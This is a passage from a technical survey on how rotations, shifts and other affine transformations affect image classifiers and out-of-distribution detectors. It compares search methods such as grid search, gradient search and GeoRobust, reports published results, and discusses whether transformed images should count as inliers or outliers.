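A rotation by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of a square frame empty, in four triangles at the corners, and pushes the same share of the original out of view. The simplest fill is black, which creates hard edges that the photograph did not have. Reflection mirrors the image at the border, which avoids the hard edges but can repeat an object near the border. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, choose reflection to test a runway detector so that black borders do not distort the results.

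Neither of these restores the part of the image that left the frame. Placing the original on a larger black canvas before the transformation keeps that part in view. For an image 32 pixels wide, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels require a canvas about 50 pixels wide, and the network must have been trained on images of that size.

The way an attack fills the empty corners of a transformed image can change results considerably. Engstrom's group trained one classifier on randomly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images with black corners. Under their strongest attack, its accuracy was 59.9% with black corners and 40.6% with reflections. A classifier trained with reflections did better against reflections (54.0%) than against black corners (41.5%). The group also found that training on a random mixture of the two fills came close to the better figure in both tests. Black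 corners could raise an image's OOD score by making it unlike most photographs, but they also make the image plainer, which could lower the score from a likelihood model.

### What a complete specification contains

A complete affine threat model specifies the range of every parameter, the order of the operations, the interpolation method and the fill. In their main experiments, Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction about the centre, followed by shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, with bilinear interpolation and black fill. On CIFAR-10, the largest shift is 3 pixels in each direction.

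Wang and colleagues print a matrix that multiplies the cosine terms by the scale factor but not the sine terms. With a scale factor of 1.1 and an angle of 20 degrees, this matrix actually scales by 1.09 and rotates by 18.3 degrees. This may be only a misprint, but anyone who rebuilt the attack from the formula would search a slightly different set of allowed images. The matrix also maps new positions to old ones, so a scale factor above 1 shrinks the picture.

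The shape of the allowed range of translations also matters. Wang's group limits horizontal and vertical shifts separately, so the permitted shifts form a square. TSS, an earlier verification method, limits the length of the shift, so the permitted shifts form a disc. With a limit of 22.4 pixels, the corners of the square are 31.7 pixels from the centre, well outside the disc. Wang's group therefore left translation out of its comparison with TSS.

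Engstrom and colleagues keep the transformation ranges fairly small so that the transformed image still looks similar to the original. Theau and Ducoffe limit rotation to 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank more than that.

### Average, worst of k and worst case

Let u stand for all the parameters of a transformation, and T_u(x) for the transformed image. For an outlier x and a detector score f, an experimenter can report three different quantities:

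average: the mean of f(T_u(x)) over random choices of u

worst of k: the smallest f(T_u(x)) among k random choices of u

worst case: the smallest f(T_u(x)) over every allowed u

A detector's average-case and worst-case performance can differ greatly. Suppose it flags a cat photo as out-of-distribution under 99% of the allowed transformations and accepts it under the remaining 1%. Its average detection rate on that photo is 99%, but an attacker who can find the worst-case transformation always succeeds. An attacker who picks one transformation at random succeeds 1% of the time. With ten random tries, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, and with 230 tries it is about 90%.

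The appropriate quantity depends on the threat. If nobody chooses the angle, the average gives the expected error rate. If an attacker can submit k versions and keep the best, the worst of k is appropriate. A safety rule that must hold at every angle requires the true worst case.

A search over affine transformations can miss the most damaging one, so the lowest AUROC it finds is an upper bound on the true worst-case AUROC. Comparing two detectors is therefore fair only if both faced an equally thorough search.

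### Grid, random and gradient search

Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Engstrom and colleagues use five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image. On CIFAR-10 this puts the angles 2 degrees apart and the shifts 1.5 pixels apart. The search needs only the network's outputs, but it can miss a bad transformation that falls between grid points, and each added parameter multiplies the number of queries. Ten values for each of the six affine parameters would take a million queries per image.

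A worst-of-k search draws k random transformations and keeps the most damaging one. It also needs only outputs, and the experimenter can set k to fit the budget. Its weakness, as in the cat example, is that a small region of damaging transformations takes many draws to find.

Gradient search applies projected gradient descent to the angle and the shifts instead of the pixel values. Bilinear interpolation has a derivative almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives how much a small change in angle or shift changes the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. Engstrom's version starts at a random point, takes 200 steps of 1% of the parameter range each, and requires white-box access. Yoon and colleagues instead use Metropolis-Hastings sampling on detectors, which a later section explains.

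### What Engstrom and colleagues found

Engstrom and colleagues compared these searches on the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs of everyday things). They also tested networks adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Unchanged | One random draw | Gradient | Worst of 10 | Grid |
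|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, l-infinity training | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity training | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, a random transformation lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by about a third, and the grid search lowers it to 2.8%. Rotation causes most of this drop. Accuracy is 24.7% when the search covers only angles and 66.2% when it covers only shifts. The 2.8% is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because a finer grid could only find more errors.

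Training against l-infinity attacks does little to protect a CIFAR-10 network from rotations and shifts. Its accuracy falls to 6.0%, only slightly above the ordinary network's. On MNIST, the network trained this way does far worse than the ordinary one. These results support the earlier argument that robustness inside a norm ball need not extend beyond it. When Engstrom's group combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the accuracy loss was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone.

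Some images fail more often than others. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 60.9% chance of surviving a random transformation, only about 0.7% (0.609^10) would survive ten independent draws. The actual figure is 20.1%, so many images fail often and many others fail rarely. The grid search shows that nearly all of the images that rarely fail still have some transformation that makes them fail.

Loss of important parts of the picture outside the frame cannot be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on an enlarged black canvas, trained new networks on them, and repeated the attack. Accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, where the final accuracy was lower than without the canvas. Black corners are not essential either, since an attack with reflected corners reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy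 to 5.4%. The table with that result lists 8.1% for black corners, while the main results list 2.8%. The paper does not explain the difference, so the comparison between fills is less certain than the overall drop in accuracy.

All these figures measure whether a classifier gives the right label, not how well a detector works. A rotation that only makes the classifier less sure about the cat photo would help a confidence detector flag it. The search methods also apply to detectors, because each can minimise f as easily as it can maximise a classifier's loss.

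### Why gradient search fails here

In the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single random draw, and ten random draws did far more. The reverse is true inside norm balls, where gradient methods are the standard attack.

To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The resulting surfaces are non-concave, with many peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs whichever is nearest. The angles that fool a classifier also come in scattered groups, so an ImageNet photograph may be misclassified at one angle, correctly classified a few degrees further on, and misclassified again after that. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks, but they also have large flat areas where the search has no gradient to follow.

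Interpolation may also limit gradient-based search, because the derivative of an interpolated value depends only on the four pixels around its current position. A 30-degree rotation moves a pixel 10 pixels from the centre by more than 5 pixels, so the gradient at the start contains no information about the values along its path. The loss surface also has only three dimensions, so a search that stops improving in one direction has few others to try, whereas in an l-infinity ball it usually has thousands.

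Theau and Ducoffe found the same weakness in a newer kind of system, which estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image. A neural network locates the four corners of a runway, and a geometric solver converts them to a position. They tested it on 100 images with rotations of up to 30 degrees, and counted an estimate as a failure if it was more than 1,000 metres off. APGD, a modern version of projected gradient descent, did no better than random search, and did worse when the attack could also change the contrast.

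Theau and Ducoffe had to replace the usual solver with one that gradients can pass through. On the network's own predictions, the two solvers had similar median errors, 5.9% and 6.8%, but the replacement made some very large errors. They attribute APGD's failure entirely to the shape of the loss surface. Given the earlier results on classifiers, that is probably the main cause, but the test does not fully rule out that the solver contributed.

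### Lipschitz optimisation and GeoRobust

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit L on how fast it can change. Suppose that rotating a cat photo changes its detector score by at most 0.05 per degree, and that the scores at 0 and 10 degrees are 0.9 and 0.6. The lowest possible score between those angles is

(0.9 + 0.6)/2 − 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.5

With a threshold of 0.3, the detector is guaranteed to flag the photo at every angle from 0 to 10 degrees, including angles that nobody tried. If L were 0.2 per degree, the calculation would give −0.25, which rules out nothing, and the search would have to test more angles in that range. Durand and colleagues describe this procedure, which keeps splitting any interval whose bound allows a worse result than the search has already found.

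The Lipschitz constant L is hard to determine. Wang and colleagues prove that L is finite for the transformation step, because an interpolated pixel value can change by at most 1 for each pixel of movement along an axis. But the network that receives the image has its own L, and computing its smallest valid value is NP-hard, so an exact answer is impractical for large networks.

Their tool, GeoRobust, gets round this with DIRECT, an algorithm from 1993 that does not need to know L. A search over one angle shows how it works:

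1. DIRECT divides the range from −30 to 30 degrees into three equal intervals and tests the middle of each. Say the scores are 0.7 at −20 degrees, 0.9 at 0 and 0.5 at 20.
2. It divides the interval with the lowest score, around 20 degrees, into three smaller ones. The new scores are 0.6 at 13.3 degrees and 0.4 at 26.7.
3. It now compares the best small interval with the best large one. The lowest score that an interval could contain is the score in its middle minus L times half its width. This gives 0.4 − 3.3L around 26.7 degrees and 0.7 − 10L around −20 degrees.
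4. The small interval is more promising if L is below 0.045 per degree, and the large one if L is above that. Since L could be either, DIRECT divides both.

Each round therefore refines the best result so far and also explores a large region that has had little testing. With several parameters, the intervals become boxes. GeoRobust also divides extra boxes in each round, because a graphics processor can test a batch of images in little more time than a single image.

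The method comes with a convergence guarantee. After T rounds, the gap between the lowest value found and the true minimum is less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

where n is the number of parameters and K is the Lipschitz constant after rescaling every parameter range to length 1. Halving this bound takes roughly twice as many rounds with one parameter, 16 times as many with four, and 64 times as many with all six. Because K is unknown, the formula promises success eventually without showing how close a finished search has come.

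Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with the simpler searches on a ResNet50 classifier, a common type of image network, which was correct on 74% of the ImageNet photographs they used. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%, all in combination:

| Search | Queries per image | Seconds per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust | about 1,300 | 4.5 | 46% |
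| Random | 8,000 | 19.1 | 49% |
| Grid | 100,000 | 251.3 | 46% |

GeoRobust matched the grid search with about 1% of the queries. With rotation and translation only, it reduced accuracy to 46%, compared with 49% for a grid of 10,000 points, which shows that even a large grid can miss the worst case. With rotation alone, all three searches reduced accuracy to 58%, so a few thousand random tries may well be enough for a single parameter.

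GeoRobust reports the worst transformation it has found and an estimate of how much worse the true one could be. The estimate uses the steepest slope the search has observed so far in place of L. Wang's group counts an image as "verified" if the estimate rules out a wrong label. This is not a certificate in the sense used for GOOD, because a steeper slope could lie between the tested points. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by applying Lipschitz bounds to the pixel values, whose slopes they can limit in advance, and then using a sound verifier to pass the results through the network.

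Theau and Ducoffe found GeoRobust the strongest of their three searches at every rotation limit from 2 to 30 degrees. With wide ranges for both rotation and contrast, almost none of the position estimates stayed within 1,000 metres. Close to the runway, allowing rotations of about 15 degrees was enough to make the system fail on more than 90% of images. At medium and long range, it took about 30 degrees.

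They also report that after ten rounds the boxes selected for further division covered less than 20% of the original range, and they treat the rest as safe, which is too strong a conclusion. In the worked example, DIRECT skips the interval around 0 degrees because another interval of the same width has a lower score, but the skipped interval could still contain a narrow dip. The convergence guarantee holds only because the algorithm eventually divides every interval.

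The guarantee also fails if the score can jump. In the runway system this happens when a different detection becomes the network's first choice, and Theau and Ducoffe exclude translation for that reason. They also assign an error of 5,000 metres when the network misses the runway completely, which introduces another jump. Most detector scores should not jump, since confidence and feature distance normally vary continuously with the image. A score that counts how often the predicted label changes would jump, so GeoRobust would be a heuristic search without a guarantee for that detector.

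### Larger and newer vision models

The networks in the 2017 experiments are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues later ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, with the same limits on rotation, shift and scale as in their ResNet50 comparison. Accuracy fell from 64.4% to 10.6% for the weakest, ResNet34, and from 85.6% to 65.6% for the strongest, a large version of BEiT with about 230 million parameters. They conclude that larger models tend to be more robust, but ResNet101 kept 54.2% accuracy with 45 million parameters, while a vision transformer with almost twice as many kept only 23.4%. Adversarial training again made little difference. One version of Inception v3 kept 30.6% with it and 28.2% without.

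*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested how typical transformations affect vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It applied 49 kinds of image change to 11 open models, including rotations of 5, 15 and 30 degrees and shears of up to 25 degrees. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, rotation was never among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models in the main comparison. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the fifth most harmful change lowered the score by 5.7 percentage points, so a 30-degree rotation lowered it by no more than that. Flipping the image vertically lowered the nine models' scores by 10.3 points on average, and the strongest resampling lowered one model's score by 34 points.

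Saxena and colleagues tested each image with one fixed version of each change and did not search for the worst angle. Their results are more encouraging than the older ones, but they correspond to the one-random-draw column in the table above. On ImageNet, the loss in that column was about 13 points, while the grid search found a loss of 45. A small average loss can therefore accompany a large worst-case loss. A worst-of-10 test on these models would take only ten times as much compute as the test Saxena's group ran.

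*What DINO saw* (2026) tests a rotation that needs no interpolation and leaves no empty borders. It uses DINOv2, a network that turns images into general-purpose features, and a simple linear layer that labels each part of a photograph from those features. The test rotates the photograph by 90 degrees, extracts the features, and turns them back before the labelling step. The overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.762 to 0.456. After a shift that moved pixels off one edge and back in at the opposite edge, the overlap was 0.760, so the loss under rotation must come from the change of orientation. The test covers only one angle and a labelling task, but it shows that rotating a picture can substantially change the features that a detector based on feature distance would use. Only a test of the detector can show whether that change moves an outlier's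 features towards the inliers or away from them.

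## Whether a transformed image is still an inlier or an outlier

An attack on a detector succeeds only if the detector's answer is wrong, so the tester has to know whether the transformed image is an inlier or an outlier. A pixel change of 8/255 is normally too small to affect this, but a large rotation or shift can change it. The right answer is nearly always clear for transformed outliers, but researchers disagree about transformed inliers.

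### What a transformation has to preserve

Write y(x) for the correct answer for an image x, which is either one of the classifier's classes or "none of them". A transformation T_u preserves the meaning of x, for that classifier's task, if

y(T_u(x)) = y(x)

A detector's task is simpler than a classifier's because it only has to decide whether an image belongs to none of the in-distribution classes. A transformation can therefore change the image's correct class without changing the detector's correct answer.

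Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a factory that expects the same prediction for a normal screw before and after a geometric transformation. Their ideal detector satisfies |f(x) − f(T_u(x))| < ε for every inlier x and some very small ε. This is stricter than a working system needs, because a score can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

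How easy it is to find y(T_u(x)) depends on the task. A cat photo rotated by 30 degrees is still a cat photo, and a traffic sign classifier has no class for cats, so the image is an outlier both before and after the rotation.

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. For a classifier of all ten digits, the correct class changes but the image is still an inlier, so a detector should accept it. For a detector trained only on 6s, the same rotation turns an inlier into an outlier. At some angles in between, the shape is not clearly a 6 or a 9, and people may disagree about it. Testers can avoid turning a 6 into a 9 by limiting the angle. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) rotates digits by at most 90 degrees.

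A digit can also leave the frame. Shifting a 28-pixel-wide image 28 pixels to the right leaves the frame blank, and a detector that flags the result is correct. After a smaller shift, the visible part of a 7 might pass for a 1. Kozyra and Reinert prevent this by placing each digit on a 64×64-pixel canvas before training and testing, which leaves an 18-pixel margin on every side.

It is harder to say whether a chest X-ray turned upside down is still an inlier. It shows the same heart, and a doctor could turn it round and read it, but the clinic never produces scans in that orientation and the classifier's training data contains none. Mirroring the X-ray left to right changes its meaning more, because it puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest. Khazaie and colleagues include flips among the changes that preserve meaning, which is reasonable for photographs of cats but would not be for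 chest X-rays.

### A formal account of what the task ignores

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to replace such case-by-case judgements with a definition. Let μ_i be the average input of class i. Their semantic difference space contains every direction that can be built from the differences between class averages:

S = span(μ_1 − μ_2, ..., μ_(k−1) − μ_k)

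The covariate space consists of all directions at right angles to S. For two classes with averages (0, 0) and (4, 0), S is the horizontal axis. Long and colleagues prove that if each class is a round Gaussian cloud, the output of a linear classifier trained to convergence does not depend on position in the covariate space. Such a classifier therefore cannot distinguish an outlier class centred at (0, 9) from the class centred at (0, 0).

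The same change can make an image an outlier for one set of classes but not for another. ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds, so Long and colleagues accept an unfamiliar breed as an outlier there. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, so they think it inappropriate to expect a detector to flag an unfamiliar breed. By the same reasoning, a digit classifier needs orientation to separate 6 from 9, but a classifier that separates cats from ships does not.

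The theory is better at describing which features a classifier should ignore than at predicting which ones it will. For nonlinear models, Long and colleagues prove an upper bound on how strongly the output can respond to a covariate feature. The bound is inversely proportional to a minimum density that the feature must have in the training data. If every training photo is upright, the density at 30 degrees is zero, and the theorem gives no bound for rotated photos. This fits the results of Engstrom's group, whose classifiers misclassified many rotated images even though the rotation was irrelevant to the task.

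### Why outliers are the easier case

An outlier attack succeeds when the detector accepts a transformed image that is still an outlier. Whether the image is still an outlier is rarely in doubt. If the inliers are traffic signs, for example, rotating or stretching a photo of a cat does not make it an inlier. But a 6 is an outlier for a detector trained only on 9s, and rotating it by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9. Similarly, if a street photo shows a cat in front of a distant stop sign, enlarging and shifting it enough can push the cat out of the frame and leave only the sign. Such cases should be rare with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of a tenth of the image's width. The outlier attacks of Yoon and colleagues, which a later section covers, largely avoid this problem because a rotated house number is still neither an animal nor a vehicle.

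An inlier attack succeeds when the detector flags a transformed image that is still an inlier. Suppose a detector flags a stop sign rotated by 30 degrees. The attack has worked only if the rotated sign still counts as an inlier, since otherwise the detector was right to flag it.

### Support, density and odds

The two definitions of an outlier introduced earlier, zero density (support-based) and density below a cut-off (density-based), give different answers for the rotated sign.

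Suppose a camera sees 99.9% of signs within 5 degrees of upright, and the other 0.1% at angles spread evenly over the rest of the circle, because vehicles sometimes hit signposts. A sign at 30 degrees is an inlier under the support-based definition, but its density is about 35,000 times lower than that of an upright sign, so a density cut-off could easily make it an outlier. If vehicles never hit signposts, a sign at 30 degrees would be an outlier under both definitions. A training set of a few thousand upright signs is not enough to tell whether such tilted signs occur, so the support-based definition, though clear in principle, requires someone to judge what the process can produce.

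Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learns these frequencies well will rate every dog as much more of an outlier than every cat, which is useless if the aim is to detect other animals.

They argue that the relevant quantity is the probability that x is an outlier, which depends on a ratio. In terms of odds, it is

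odds that x is an outlier = constant × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_out is the density of the outliers. Unlike density alone, this ratio stays the same when the coordinates change. It also explains why a tilted sign can be rare and still an inlier. If the outliers are cats and mailboxes, an image of a tilted stop sign is even less likely to come from them than from the camera's normal traffic. The difficulty is that somebody has to specify p_out, and in an adversarial test the attacker chooses the outliers.

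Typicality, another alternative to density, is whether an image resembles the bulk of the data in some chosen respect. For example, a vector of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution nearly always has a length close to √3072, or about 55. The all-zero vector has the highest density but a length of 0, so a test of length rejects it, while a test of the average value accepts it. Li and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that the choice of feature is arbitrary. Rotating an image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, so the length and average of its pixel vector stay the same, and both tests would accept a sideways stop sign if they accepted the upright one. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the user ultimately has to define what counts as out of distribution.

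### Should a detector flag transformed inliers?

Researchers call a rotated inlier a case of covariate shift, meaning that its appearance has changed but its correct label has not. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all such images as inliers, some count them all as outliers, and more recent ones divide them case by case. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a set of face images for testing several kinds of robustness, counts covariate-shifted faces as outliers in one of its detection tasks and as inliers in another.

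*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the first use of covariate shift in this field to a 2020 study, Generalized ODIN, which counted every shifted image as an outlier. It also defines two later rules. In new-class detection, every shifted image of a known class is an inlier. In failure detection, a shifted image is an inlier only if the classifier labels it correctly. The rules differ on a tilted stop sign but agree on a tilted cat:

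| Rule | Tilted stop sign, read correctly | Tilted stop sign, misread | Tilted cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-class detection | accept | accept | flag |
| Detection of any shift | flag | flag | flag |
| Failure detection | accept | flag | flag |

The case for treating transformed images as inliers is that models should generalise beyond their training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a benchmark contradicts this aim if it counts shifted inliers as outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as an inlier because the classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Li and colleagues add that designers build networks and choose training data so that predictions stay the same under such changes, which makes those predictions a poor signal that a change has happened. Li and colleagues' point is a good objection to using confidence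 to detect covariate shift, but it does not show that other kinds of detector should ignore the shift.

The argument for flagging transformed images is about safety. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shift because it can make a network's results unreliable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to medicine. It counts photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts as outliers, because these make the classifier less accurate and the image's metadata does not reveal them. It does not look for a fixed boundary, since anyone who could draw one in advance would already have a perfect detector. By the same standard, an upside-down X-ray would be an outlier if it made the classifier less accurate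 and nothing in the file recorded its orientation.

Engstrom's ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled about 39 in every 100 randomly rotated and translated images. A perfect new-class detector would accept all 100, and the system would act on 39 wrong labels. A perfect detector of any distribution shift would reject all 100, including the 61 that the classifier had labelled correctly. A perfect failure detector would flag only the 39 mislabelled images.

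Failure detection therefore looks best for a system that can hand over to a person, and *OODBench* (2026) reports that research has been moving towards it. But it makes detectors harder to compare, because the same tilted sign can be an inlier for one classifier and an outlier for another. It also changes what counts as a successful attack. If a rotation makes the classifier misclassify a sign, the detector should flag it, so the attacker no longer succeeds by getting it flagged. The attacker succeeds by finding a rotation that the classifier misclassifies and the detector accepts, or one that the classifier classifies correctly and the detector flags. New-class detection avoids these complications and suits comparisons across classifiers, but a good result doesn't mean that accepted images get the right label.

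### TASTE and sensitivity to the task

Kozyra and Reinert take a position between the two. Their detector, TASTE, is meant to respond to a shift in the data only if the classifier is sensitive to it. Let g(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class, and p the density of the training images. TASTE computes

r(x) = Δg(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇g(x) − D

The gradient ∇log p(x) points toward small pixel changes that would make the image more like the training data, and ∇g(x) points toward those that raise the class probability fastest. Their product is large in magnitude when they line up or oppose each other, and zero when they are at right angles. The term Δg(x) is the sum of g's second derivatives. With the exact density, the first two terms together average to zero over the training distribution. In practice another network has to estimate ∇log p, so D subtracts the average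 that remains on training data.

In a two-dimensional example, the training data come from a standard normal distribution centred at (0, 0), and the task is to compute g(x) = x_2 − x_1. Here ∇log p(x) = −x, ∇g = (−1, 1), and Δg = 0, so r(x) = x_1 − x_2. Moving the data 10 units along one diagonal, to a centre of (7.07, 7.07), leaves the average of r at 0, which is appropriate because the distribution of correct answers does not change. If the data move 10 units along the other diagonal instead, to (7.07, −7.07), the average rises to 14.1. Both centres are equally far from the origin, so density does not distinguish the two shifts. When Kozyra and Reinert ran this experiment with a small network trained on the task, the magnitude of TASTE's response peaked in the same directions as the network's errors.

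They then tested it on MNIST digits, using the enlarged canvas. Shifts left both the classifier's accuracy and the average of r almost unchanged. As the rotation angle grew, accuracy dropped and r rose. Likelihood scores did not separate the harmless shifts from the harmful rotations. The test changes only the geometry of the images, not their noise or colour. But it averages r over a set of images, and telling sets apart is easier than judging a single image. The classifier averages its final features over all positions in the image, which helps to explain why shifts had so little effect. Shifts are not harmless in general, since Engstrom's group found errors under the worst ones.

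A classifier can be sensitive to a change and still label the image correctly, or be insensitive to the features that mark an image as an outlier. This may be one reason TASTE does worse than some simpler methods on ordinary outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, its average AUROC on five standard outlier sets was 0.765, against 0.852 for the energy score. But it had the highest overall average, 0.630, in a comparison that also included adversarial pixel changes and damaged images.

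### Rotated inliers that should pass

Khazaie and colleagues tested detectors on image sets that include transformed inliers and count them as inliers. Each detector is trained on one CIFAR-10 class, and the outliers come from the other nine. In their cleanest experiment, the inliers are airplanes and the only transformation is a 90-degree rotation.

The test set combines upright and rotated airplanes. If it contains equal numbers of each, as its definition implies, the combined AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups. The last column below gives the AUROC for rotated airplanes alone, calculated from this average.

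| Detector | Upright | Upright and rotated | Rotated alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FITYMI | 0.992 | 0.946 | 0.90 |
| PANDA | 0.875 | 0.760 | 0.65 |
| DN2 | 0.831 | 0.663 | 0.50 |
| CSI | 0.898 | 0.521 | 0.14 |

DN2 scores an image by its distance from the nearest training image in a pretrained network's feature space. It could not tell rotated airplanes from other objects. CSI did far worse than chance. It rated a rotated airplane as more outlier-like than a bird or a truck about 86% of the time, because its training treats rotated inliers as outliers. Someone who wants detectors to flag rotated inliers would call this result a success.

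The experiment covers one class and one angle and does not search for the worst case. Khazaie and colleagues' larger tests cover all ten classes, but they mix geometric changes (rotations by 90 and 270 degrees, a flip, and a crop that keeps 75% to 80% of the image) with random changes of colour and brightness. Like DN2, the detectors measure distance to the nearest training image, using features from four networks pretrained on ImageNet. With ResNet152, the average AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.684. With ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, it fell only from 0.993 to 0.939. On larger photographs from 30 ImageNet classes, the ViT-L/16 figure fell only from 0.9996 to 0.9988, though these classes come from the dataset used to pretrain the network.

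Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 raised the ResNet152 result on transformed CIFAR-10 images from 0.684 to 0.909. It also raised the result on unaltered images from 0.895 to 0.978, so only part of the gain comes from better handling of the transformations. Rescaling made almost no difference for ViT-L/16.

### Rotated inliers that should be flagged

Kozyra and Reinert count the same kind of image the other way. They treat unaltered CIFAR-10 images as inliers and images from CIFAR-10-P as outliers. CIFAR-10-P applies gradual changes to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the results for each change are separate, so the effect of geometry is visible on its own:

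| Change | Plain confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.701 | 0.735 | 0.611 | 0.682 |
| Translation | 0.652 | 0.688 | 0.576 | 0.632 |
| Shear | 0.664 | 0.700 | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| Scaling | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.624 | 0.645 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.507 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.511 |

All four geometric changes raise the scores of inliers on every detector in the table, while the mild noise has almost no effect. The ideal AUROC is 0.5 for a researcher who wants detectors to ignore covariate shift and 1 for one who wants them to flag it. Mahalanobis comes closest to 0.5, and no detector is near 1. With the same classifier, plain confidence gives an AUROC of 0.804 for house numbers, which are real outliers. Rotation therefore moves the scores of inliers a good part of the way towards those of outliers.

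TASTE is not clearly better than the simpler scores here, but it does better on rotation by another measure, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its rate is 0.731, compared with 0.846 to 0.948 for the other five detectors with published results for each change. Neither measure shows whether TASTE flags the images that the classifier gets wrong, as a failure detector would need to.

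### Full-spectrum benchmarks

A full-spectrum benchmark contains real outliers and two kinds of inliers, ordinary and covariate-shifted. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced this setting and found that leading detectors relied too heavily on covariate shift, so they easily misclassified shifted inliers as outliers. *ImageNet-OOD* also found that every detector it tested was sensitive to covariate shift.

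These results are only indirect evidence about affine transformations. In a common version of the benchmark, which uses 200 ImageNet classes, the shifted inliers come from ImageNet-C (corrupted images), ImageNet-R (other styles of picture, such as drawings) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), according to *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). ImageNet-C includes a wavy elastic distortion but no rotation, translation or shear. Orientation and size may vary in the other two sets, but so does nearly everything else, so a drop in AUROC cannot be attributed to geometry.

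Many comparisons still leave out shifted inliers. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) uses ordinary test images as the inliers in its main results, as is standard. A high AUROC in such a comparison doesn't show how often the detector would flag a tilted stop sign as an outlier.

### The cost of training for detection

Training a classifier to detect outliers can make it worse at recognising altered inliers. Li and colleagues compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, averaging results over three training runs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the outlier sets they tried, but it lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted inliers by more than 10%. These inliers came from two other photo collections with the same classes and from CIFAR-10-C, a set of images altered by noise, blur,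 weather effects and similar changes.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training that makes the classifier uncertain over a wide range of inputs, some of which resemble altered inliers. The same could happen with rotated inliers, but the experiment did not test affine transformations. If it did happen, outlier exposure would look better under a rule that every shifted image should be flagged, and worse under a rule that the classifier should recognise a tilted sign.

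## Generative models and adversarial distributions

A search over rotations and shifts can only find altered versions of images that the tester already has. A generative model can also produce new outliers, such as synthetic images of house numbers. Yoon and colleagues treat the transformed images and the generated images as two sets that an attacker can explore by changing a few numbers, and search both with the same algorithm.

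### Variation models

A variation model is the set of images that a generator g can produce from a bounded set Z of codes:

T_g = { g(z) : z in Z }

A code z is a short list of numbers. If it contains d numbers, T_g has at most d dimensions.

For affine transformations, z holds the parameters and g applies them to one particular outlier. For newly generated images, g is a neural network that needs no photograph as input. Yoon and colleagues use StyleGAN2, which is a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network turns random codes into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones, and training adjusts the first network to make the second one's task harder. Yoon and colleagues trained one StyleGAN2 on house numbers and another on celebrity faces. They also tested simple changes of colour:

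| Variation model | Numbers in the code | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 5 | rotation −45 to 45 degrees; horizontal and vertical shifts −10 to 10 pixels; scale factor 0.9 to 1.5; shear −30 to 30 degrees |
| Colour | 4 | brightness and contrast 0.5 to 1.5; saturation 0 to 2; hue −0.5 to 0.5 |
| StyleGAN2 | 64 | any point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 |

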